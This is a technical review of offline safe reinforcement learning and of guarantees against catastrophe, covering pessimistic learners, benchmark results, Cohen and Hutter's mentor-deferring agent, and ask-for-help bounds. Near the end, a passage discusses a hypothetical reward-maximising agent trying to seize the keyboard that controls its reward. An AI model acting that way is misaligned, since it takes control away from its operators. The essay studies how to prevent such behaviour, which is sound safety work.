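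A recorded catastrophe breaks the first part of the condition. When a log includes a fall as the end of an episode, the fallen state is in the data, so a robot that falls and stays down never leaves the data. Li and colleagues therefore removed the falls before training with wrong rewards. On the log of random hopper actions, removing them had a larger effect than changing the reward. With the true reward, ATAC's policies lasted 567 steps after the falls were removed, up from 79.

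The effect can also lead the learner to choose the more dangerous option. If every reward is set to zero in the log with 900 trips on the shortcut and 100 on the main road, LCB's scores are just the negative penalties, −0.049 for the shortcut and −0.148 for the main road. The learner therefore takes the shortcut and wrecks the vehicle on 3% of trips. With zero rewards in this one-decision problem, the survival instinct makes the learner choose whichever road the drivers used more.

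Longer episodes give more protection because a wreck cuts the record short. Suppose one vehicle makes trip after trip, all rewards are zero, and a wreck leads to a state with no further data. The learner gives that state the lowest possible value, which is −100 if γ = 0.99 and rewards range from −1 to 1. With the same 900 shortcut trips and 100 main-road trips, and a penalty of 1/√n per trip, always taking the main road scores −10. At the true 3% wreck rate, the shortcut scores about −76, so the learner avoids it. But if the recorded wreck rate is below about one in 1,300, the shortcut's smaller penalty outweighs its risk, and the learner takes it every time. At one wreck in 2,000 trips, it would have a 39% chance of losing the vehicle within 1,000 trips.

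Deleting the dangerous records does not solve this problem when accidents are random. Li and colleagues suggest meeting the condition on the data by filtering out unsafe states. This works if the state and the action determine whether a step is unsafe, because deleting the unsafe steps then makes those actions unfamiliar. On the shortcut, the same action leads to an arrival on one trip and a wreck on another. Deleting the 27 wrecked trips leaves only the 873 arrivals, so the route looks perfectly safe.

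This also limits how useful the effect would be in medicine. Li and colleagues hope that a learner could avoid harming patients without first seeing patients harmed. That could work if the harm comes from treatments that no clinician in the log used. But if a standard treatment rarely but randomly causes harm, the survival instinct biases the learner towards that treatment.

### A test with unsafe steps removed

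Li and colleagues also tested the idea on 16 logs from Safety Gymnasium, in which a simulated point or car moves towards goals, pushes objects, presses buttons or drives in circles. The logs record a cost for unsafe steps. The researchers deleted every step with a cost, then trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest without any safety signal. They counted a policy as safe if its average total cost per episode was at most 34.29.

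ATAC was within the cost limit on nine of the 16 tasks and PSPI on six. The best specialised safe methods, chosen separately for each task, were within it on seven, even though they used the whole log and were given the cost limit. Simple filtering therefore did about as well as methods designed for safety, although all of them often exceeded the limit.

The failures on the circle tasks are evidence against the idea that safe data make a safe policy. In the car versions, ATAC's average cost was between 5.5 and 6 times the limit, or roughly 190 to 204 per episode, even though the log it trained on contained no unsafe steps. Li and colleagues suspect that it is hard to learn a safe policy from these logs, since the specialised methods also struggled. The second part of their condition may fail here, because the data left after removing the unsafe steps may not contain a complete path that stays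 inside the safe region.

Filtering does not suit every method. FISOR failed on all of Xue and colleagues' violation-free logs, although its cost limit was much stricter.

### Methods that learn from recorded costs

Researchers usually compare offline safe methods on the DSRL benchmark, which has 38 tasks: 21 from Safety Gymnasium, eight with robots in the Bullet simulator and nine driving tasks. In the Bullet tasks, a robot either runs quickly between two boundaries, often with a speed limit, or follows a circle within a restricted region. The logs record rewards and costs, and the learner is given a limit on total cost. The benchmark divides a policy's average cost by that limit to get its normalised cost, and the policy passes if this is at most 1. For the Safety Gymnasium tasks, the standard limits are 20, 40 and 80.

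An average cost of 20 allows violations in every episode. These violations are also not catastrophes in the sense used here, because a robot that leaves its region can come back, and the cost keeps adding up.

*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares several methods on the eight Bullet tasks with a much stricter cost limit of 5. Constraints penalised Q-learning (CPQ), from 2022, treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe and updates its reward estimates only from safe steps. COptiDICE, also from 2022, reweights the logged steps to match the states and actions of a good policy that stays within the cost limit. FISOR, from 2024, is designed to avoid all violations by choosing only actions from which it estimates that the robot can stay safe.

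The paper's own method, O3SRL, subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and trains an ordinary offline method on the result. Every ten training steps, a bandit algorithm chooses λ from five values between 0 and 5, which avoids estimating the policy's cost from the log. The theory covers an average of the policies from all rounds, but the experiments use only the last policy, to save memory.

| Method | Tasks within the limit, of 8 | Highest normalised cost | Average normalised reward |
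|---|---|---|---|
| CPQ | 5 | 2.35 | 0.30 |
| COptiDICE | 1 | 17.40 | 0.55 |
| FISOR | 6 | 2.52 | 0.37 |
| O3SRL | 8 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

CPQ stayed within the limit on some tasks by doing almost nothing. On one circle task, its cost and reward were both zero. COptiDICE earned the most reward but exceeded the limit on every task except one.

O3SRL's result is the best of the four, but each figure averages only 60 episodes, 20 from each of three training runs. Its highest normalised cost, on a task with a flying drone, is 0.68 with a standard deviation of 1.18 across the three runs. Since costs can't be negative, two of the runs must have had a cost near zero and the third about twice the permitted cost. The method passes on this task because its cost is averaged over three policies, but an operator would deploy only one of them.

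The result also depends on the cap on λ. In the simulator, lowering the cap from 5 to 2 raised the normalised cost from 0.23 to 13.32 on one circle task and from 0.11 to 8.07 on another. The paper's claim that the cap makes no difference to the solution is therefore false in these experiments, as it was in the delivery example. On seven further tasks with a limit of 10, O3SRL met the limit on six. FISOR, which aims to avoid violations entirely, had average costs of about 149 and 180 on two of the seven.

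### A budget that changes at every step

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, avoid the price λ altogether. Their method, BCRL, first ignores the reward and learns from the log the lowest expected future cost Q_C*(s, a) that any policy could achieve after taking action a in state s. The agent then carries a budget δ and may take only actions for which Q_C*(s, a) is at most δ. After each step the budget becomes

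δ′ = V_C*(s′) + (δ − Q_C*(s, a))/γ

where V_C*(s′) is the lowest expected future cost from the next state. The method trains IQL on the logged steps, each paired with a budget large enough to permit the logged action.

The update raises the budget after bad luck so that the agent always has a permitted action. If a random event puts the agent in a state where a cost of 10 is unavoidable, the new budget is at least 10. The guarantee therefore covers only expected cost, and it assumes exact values of Q_C*.

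Suppose that in the delivery example a wreck has a cost of 1, 0.1% of shortcut trips end in a wreck, and the limit on expected cost is 0.0005. BCRL then always takes the main road, because the shortcut's expected cost is 0.001, twice the limit. This is more cautious than necessary, since the best policy would take the shortcut half the time. With a limit of 0.001, BCRL may take the shortcut on every trip. If the log contains no wrecks, the learned cost of the shortcut is 0, which is within any limit.

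BCRL's average cost was within the limit on all 38 benchmark tasks, with each average taken over three training runs, three cost limits and 20 episodes for each combination. Its average normalised cost was 0.57 on the Safety Gymnasium tasks, 0.67 on the Bullet tasks and 0.81 on the driving tasks. LSPC, a 2025 method that first learns a generative model of the data, averaged slightly above the limit on all three groups of tasks.

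These averages also hide large violations. On one task in which a point robot presses buttons, BCRL's normalised cost averaged 0.79, with a standard deviation of 2.10. Non-negative costs with this mean and standard deviation must include at least one that is more than five times the limit.

Brahmanage and Kumar also tested random outcomes, which matter more for the shortcut. In a small grid where moves sometimes go in the wrong direction, they compared BCRL with the exact optimum computed from the known probabilities. BCRL stayed within the cost limits whenever a feasible policy existed, and its return was only slightly below the optimum. The test shows that the budget rule can handle known randomness, but it doesn't show that a learner can discover a rare danger from a log.

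### The rarest violation a test could detect

For each experiment, the table shows the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of catastrophe per episode if a test with that many episodes had no catastrophes. These are the exact limits that the rule of three approximates. The last column treats each trained policy separately, since an operator would deploy only one.

| Experiment | What it reports | Test episodes | Limit from all episodes | Limit for one policy |
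|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, robots that can fall | average steps before the end | 500 (10 runs × 50) | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| O3SRL, Bullet tasks | average cost | 60 (3 runs × 20) | 4.9% | 14% |
| BCRL, benchmark tasks | average cost | 180 (3 runs × 3 limits × 20) | 1.7% | 14% at each limit |
| BCRL, ship navigation | rate of close encounters | 300 (3 runs × 100) | 1.0% | 3.0% |

Most of these experiments do not report a count of violations, so these limits are optimistic. If an unsafe step costs 1, a normalised cost of 0.02 at a cost limit of 5 means about six unsafe steps in O3SRL's 60 episodes. Those steps could all come from one episode or be spread over as many as six. A reported cost of 0.00 could still include one unsafe step because of rounding.

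A policy that always took the shortcut, with its 3% wreck rate, would have a 16% chance of no wrecks in 60 episodes and a 54% chance in 20. A benchmark that runs each policy for 20 episodes would therefore pass it more often than not, even if no wrecks were allowed.

The ship-navigation test comes closest to reporting how often something dangerous happens. Brahmanage and Kumar took about two years of recorded ship movements in the Singapore Strait, selected the most congested fifth of the situations, and had one simulated ship follow the learned policy while the others repeated their recorded routes. The rate of close encounters, defined as coming within 555 metres of another vessel, was 30% for the human captains and 26% for BCRL. If the rate counts episodes, its standard error over 300 episodes is about 2.5 percentage points, so the 4-point improvement could easily be due to chance. CCAC,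 a competing method, had a rate of only 11%, but its ship never reached the destination, while BCRL's did 88% of the time.

### Familiar dangers that rarely happen

The robots that learned to stay upright from wrong rewards are good evidence that pessimistic methods can avoid unfamiliar actions, because the robots had no other reason to avoid falling. The experiments with cost-based methods show that a learner can keep an average cost low when its log records many costs and the costs follow fairly predictably from what the robot does. Neither kind of experiment tests the shortcut case, in which a familiar action nearly always goes well but occasionally, at random, ends in a catastrophe.

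Ma and colleagues' experiment with CODAC in a region with random penalties comes closest to testing whether pessimistic methods avoid rare catastrophes. But the data contained many of those penalties, so the danger was not rare.

A test of rare catastrophes would need random accidents in both the log and the simulator, at rates low enough that many logs contain none. It would also need to count the episodes with an accident separately for each trained policy. Distinguishing a policy with no accidents from one with an accident in every 1,000 episodes takes about 3,000 episodes, 150 times the 20 per policy in the benchmark tests. Running that many is practical in a simulator, but if the training log contains no accidents, longer tests can only reveal the learner's failure, not correct it.

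## What does a guarantee aimed at catastrophes themselves look like?

The earlier bounds on catastrophe were derived from bounds on other quantities, such as return, cost or the number of clean trips. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses the event directly. It proves that, with high probability, its agent never causes a given event that has not happened before. This guarantee covers the agent's whole life instead of a single trip, and the designers don't have to describe the event. The agent isn't a purely offline learner, because it keeps learning after deployment and can hand a decision to a mentor, which may be a person or a policy that the designers already trust.

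### How the agent decides

Cohen and Hutter do without states. Their agent uses the whole history of actions, observations and rewards, together with a countable collection of world-models. Each world-model gives the probability of the next observation and reward after any history, and one of them, μ, is the true world. The agent starts with a prior weight w(ν) for each model ν and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At every step it does the following:

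1. Rank the world-models by weight and take them from the top until their total weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the degree of pessimism.
2. For each policy, compute the expected discounted return under every model in this set. The lowest figure is the policy's pessimistic value.
3. Find the policy with the highest pessimistic value.
4. Draw a world-model at random according to the weights, and a model of the mentor in the same way. Compute the return of that mentor in that world.
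5. Let the mentor choose the action if this return exceeds the pessimistic value from line 3 by more than a random positive margin, or if every policy has a pessimistic value of 0. Otherwise follow the policy from line 3.

Suppose the agent gives 90% of its belief to a world where a frozen river crossing holds the vehicle and earns 0.95 per trip. It gives 7% to a world where the ice breaks and all rewards stop, and 3% to other worlds. At β = 0.95, the set contains the first two worlds, so crossing has a pessimistic value of 0 and the agent prefers the main road. At β = 0.85, the set contains only the first world, so the agent crosses the ice.

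### Why the agent does not cause a new event

An event E is a set of histories that each end in an action. E happens at a step if the history so far, together with the action taken there, belongs to the set. Suppose the collection contains every world-model that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory, and that a program can also check within such limits whether E happens. Theorem 11 of Cohen and Hutter then gives

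Pr(at every step, if E has not happened before, the agent does not make it happen) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ))

The mentor may still cause E. The constant c_E is positive and depends on E.

The proof uses a world-model μ_E that matches the true world μ until E happens and gives a reward of 0 at every step from then on. This model belongs to the collection because a program can simulate μ and check whether E has happened.

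1. Until E happens, μ and μ_E give the same probability to everything the agent observes. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both weights by the same factor, and their ratio stays at w(μ_E)/w(μ), which is c_E. No observation can count against μ_E while E has not happened.
2. The true model is unlikely to lose much of its weight. When the observations come from μ, the expected next value of 1/w(μ) always equals its current value. By Doob's inequality, a non-negative quantity of this kind reaches c times its starting value with probability at most 1/c. The weight of μ therefore ever falls to 1/c of its prior value with probability at most 1/c.
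3. Set c = c_E w(μ)/(1 − β). With at least the probability in the theorem, the weight of μ stays above (1 − β)/c_E forever. As long as E has not happened, the weight of μ_E then stays above 1 − β.
4. The models outside the agent's set have a total weight below 1 − β, so μ_E must be inside it.
5. A policy whose next action causes E earns nothing under μ_E, so its pessimistic value is 0. If some other policy has a positive value, the agent prefers that one. If none does, the mentor decides.

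Since c_E w(μ) equals w(μ_E), the failure probability is at most (1 − β)/w(μ_E). This bound doesn't grow with the number of trips, unlike the bound for T trips in the section on the confidence level. But it can be useless if the prior gives μ_E little weight. If w(μ_E) is one in a million, β = 0.99 gives a bound of 10,000, and a bound of 1% requires β = 0.99999999.

A log can help by raising the weight of the true world μ. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for the first N steps and using the resulting weights as the new prior, which can make the weight of μ quite large. If the log gives μ half of the total weight and c_E is 0.001, a failure probability of 1% requires β = 0.999995. The log doesn't change c_E, because clean data is equally likely under μ and μ_E.

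### Pessimism that does not wear off

The LCB penalty shrinks as an action is repeated. For the main road, it falls from 0.148 after 100 trips to 0.015 after 10,000. If E is, say, the first drive onto the river, those trips don't change the ratio between μ_E and μ.

Both methods avoid the untried river crossing if some other route has a good record. They differ when the danger lies in a combination of familiar steps. Suppose the vehicle's brakes need a check every few weeks, and the logged state does not record when they were last checked. LCB then treats each trip on the main road as familiar, and LCB's penalty keeps falling. But the thirtieth trip in a row without a check has no precedent, and Theorem 11 covers it.

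Delayed harm is harder to cover, because the theorem concerns the step at which E happens. In a forum post that shares the paper's title, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen (michaelcohen, 2020) notes that "taking an action that eventually causes E with probability at least p" is itself an event, which happens as soon as the agent takes the action. But checking for it may take more computation than checking for E, so it may fall outside the limits on the collection. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, by the agent's own pessimistic estimate, causing E cannot help it earn reward, because μ_E gives no reward after E.

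### Actions with a precedent

The theorem does not rule out the agent repeating an action that has already happened and carries a small chance of catastrophe. This is because E depends only on the history and the action, whereas a wreck on the shortcut depends on chance after the vehicle sets out.

If E is "the record contains a wreck", E happens one step after the wreck, whatever the agent does next. At that step every policy has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent hands the decision to the mentor. The theorem's condition holds because the mentor chose the action that completed E, even though the vehicle was already wrecked.

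Defining E as "taking an action with at least a one-in-10,000 chance of a wreck" works better. It covers the first drive onto the river if the ice is that dangerous. But if the shortcut is that dangerous and the mentor has taken it even once, E has already happened, and the theorem places no limit on later trips by that route or on any other action with at least that chance of a wreck.

The worst-case rule doesn't keep the agent off the shortcut indefinitely either. Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, every model in the agent's set correctly predicts the results of the agent's own behaviour. Models that exaggerate the risk of a familiar action lose weight over time. Suppose the agent starts with equal belief in a safe shortcut and in one with a 3% wreck rate. Each clean trip multiplies the odds of the dangerous version by 0.97, so that version drops out of the set after 97 clean trips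 at β = 0.95 and after 303 at β = 0.9999. LCB needed 78 clean trips to choose the shortcut, so for a repeated action the two kinds of pessimism weaken in much the same way.

Suppose the true wreck rate is one in 10,000 and the models in the set agree on it. If γ = 0.99 and the agent earns almost no reward after a wreck, always taking the shortcut has a higher discounted return than always taking the main road when the wreck rate is below about one in 4,500. The agent therefore takes the shortcut every time and has a 63% chance of losing the vehicle within 10,000 trips.

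An event about accumulated risk could in principle prevent this. Let E be "the wreck chances of all actions since deployment add up to 5%". E has no precedent on the first day. If β is high enough for this E, the agent won't cause E, so after at most 499 trips on the shortcut it must stop or ask the mentor. As long as the mentor doesn't cause E either, the lifetime chance of a wreck is at most 5% plus the theorem's failure probability.

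One difficulty is that the program that checks E must compute the true wreck chance of every action, which makes the event complicated and its weight w(μ_E) probably tiny. Another is that the mentor can remove the limit. If the mentor takes the shortcut on the trip that crosses the line, E has happened, and the agent may use the route freely from then on.

The agent can also do often what the mentor does rarely. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take goes to 0 as β approaches 1, but this does not limit how often the agent takes an action the mentor takes occasionally. In their example, the mentor tosses a fair coin, with a reward of 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails, and the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half for every value of β. In the delivery case, a mentor who takes the shortcut on 1% of trips, at a wreck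 rate of one in 10,000, loses a vehicle about once in a million trips. The theorem is consistent with an agent that learns to take the shortcut every time and loses a vehicle about once in 10,000 trips.

### What the theorem costs

The agent is idealised. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates its policy, but it evaluates every possible history up to a planning horizon. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Even with two actions, two rewards and one observation, there are 4⁴⁵⁹ (about 10²⁷⁶) histories. In a post, Michaelcohen suggests approximating the worst case with an adversary that searches for a simple world-model that fits past data and makes the agent's plan look bad. Michaelcohen acknowledges that the safety result might not hold under such an approximation.

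The proof also assumes that the true world is in the collection. This assumption is mild if the collection contains all computable world-models, but the agent then can't compute its beliefs exactly. A smaller collection makes the computation easier but the assumption less plausible.

Designers can't list all the catastrophes that concern them, so they don't know w(μ_E) for each one and can't calculate how high β must be. They can only set β very high, which makes the agent defer to the mentor often. For example, "the thousandth step" is a simple event that any action at that step causes. If the model of this event stays in the set, the agent must hand that step to the mentor, and the same is true for many other harmless events that haven't happened before. Michaelcohen isn't sure how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that its designers could trust.

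Rohin Shah, who reviewed the work for the *Alignment Newsletter*, raised a related objection in a comment on the post. He thinks it is valuable that risk aversion in new situations can make an agent safe, but he doubts that a method with no knowledge of human values can rule out all catastrophes and still be useful enough to replace other techniques.

Part of the reply is that a moderate β might already prevent some dangerous plans. In michaelcohen's example, one of the agent's hypotheses is that its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, and the other is that it depends on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An agent that maximises expected reward may try to seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent with both hypotheses in its set gives this plan no more value than it has under the first hypothesis, which is presumably very little. Cohen and Hutter present this as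 an informal argument and do not claim that it settles the matter.

The performance results hold only in the limit. The agent's value eventually reaches at least the mentor's, and the probability that it asks the mentor goes to 0, but Cohen and Hutter do not bound how long either takes. They note that such bounds on lost reward are impossible in general environments, because these may contain traps that an agent cannot leave.

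*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* also objects to how this line of work compares the agent with the mentor. The comparison starts from the agent's own history. If the agent has wrecked the vehicle, the mentor couldn't earn anything from that point either, so the agent counts as having matched the mentor.

### Asking for help when errors are permanent

Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian beliefs because they are hard to compute. In their model, the agent meets a situation x at each of T steps and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ_t(x, y) is the chance that taking action y in situation x avoids a catastrophe at step t, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers.

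The regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question to go to 0 as T grows. Standard online learning requires only that the average loss per step go to 0, which allows any number of catastrophes as long as they become rare.

The agent can learn from the mentor's answers because of an assumption called local generalization. If π^m is the mentor's policy, then for some constant L and any two situations x and x′,

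|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

If the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the added risk is at most L times the distance between the two situations.

This is not enough by itself, because an agent must still either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. With L = 1 and 10,000 sections, the wrong action adds a risk of one in 40,000 on average. An agent that has asked in only a few sections guesses wrongly about half the time. Over a million steps, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million, although the mentor is certain to avoid it.

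The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in the class. At random steps it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of the policies that chose a different action. It then draws an action according to the weights, but asks the mentor instead of acting if no earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action is close enough to the present one. The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits how bad each one can be.

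*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* improves the trade-off between asking and safety. If situations have n numerical features, the sum of the agent's catastrophe chances exceeds the mentor's by at most order

L T^(−1/(2n+2)) (d log T + 1/σ)

where d measures the complexity of the policy class and σ measures how evenly situations are spread. For n = 1 and a million steps, the agent asks at about 32,000 random steps and accepts an action only if a matching earlier situation lies within 0.001. It then makes about 32 mistakes, times the factor in brackets, and each one adds a risk of at most 0.001 × L.

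The share of steps with a question falls at the same rate, T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table gives this quantity without constants and the remaining factors.

| Number of features n | After a million steps | After 10¹² steps | Steps until it reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 32% | 10% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 28% | 10⁴⁴ |

With ten features, the guarantee rules out almost nothing in any realistic deployment, because the agent has to ask questions throughout a ten-dimensional space. The earlier algorithm by Plaut and colleagues has a regret of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and a question rate of order T^(−1/(4n+2)). For one feature (n = 1) and a million steps (T = 10^6), these are 1% and 10%, so it has the tighter safety bound but asks more often.

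The later paper also covers reward in environments with irreversible changes. In its example, one action leads to high reward forever and another leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. No agent can solve this problem alone, but one answer from a good mentor is enough. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, an algorithm whose total excess chance of catastrophe is at most R gets at most (T + 1)R less reward than the mentor. The algorithm's loss per step therefore goes to 0. The comparison runs the mentor and the agent separately from the same state, so an agent that permanently reduces the reward it can get receives no credit for doing as well as possible afterwards. According to the paper, earlier guarantees of this kind required a finite number of states. One, by Kosoy, also assumed a finite number of hypotheses, but under it the agent could reach the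 best possible reward even with a suboptimal mentor, provided the mentor took only safe actions and sometimes the optimal one.

Unlike Theorem 11, these bounds limit the risk that builds up over repeated actions, because they compare the agent's total chance of catastrophe over all T steps with the mentor's. If the mentor always takes the main road, the agent's total risk goes to 0 as T grows. But the bounds only limit risk relative to the mentor's. If the mentor always takes the shortcut, with its 3% wreck rate, the mentor and an agent that copies them each have only a 4.8% chance of surviving 100 trips, even though the agent's regret is zero.

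The agent also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. It must know the class of possible mentor policies and have access to the mentor at every step. The later paper describes its algorithm as not ready for practical use, but suggests that an initial offline dataset would remove the need to question the mentor across the whole space and could improve the bounds significantly. That dataset would have to record the choices of someone the operator trusts, because the algorithm treats every recorded choice as the standard to match.
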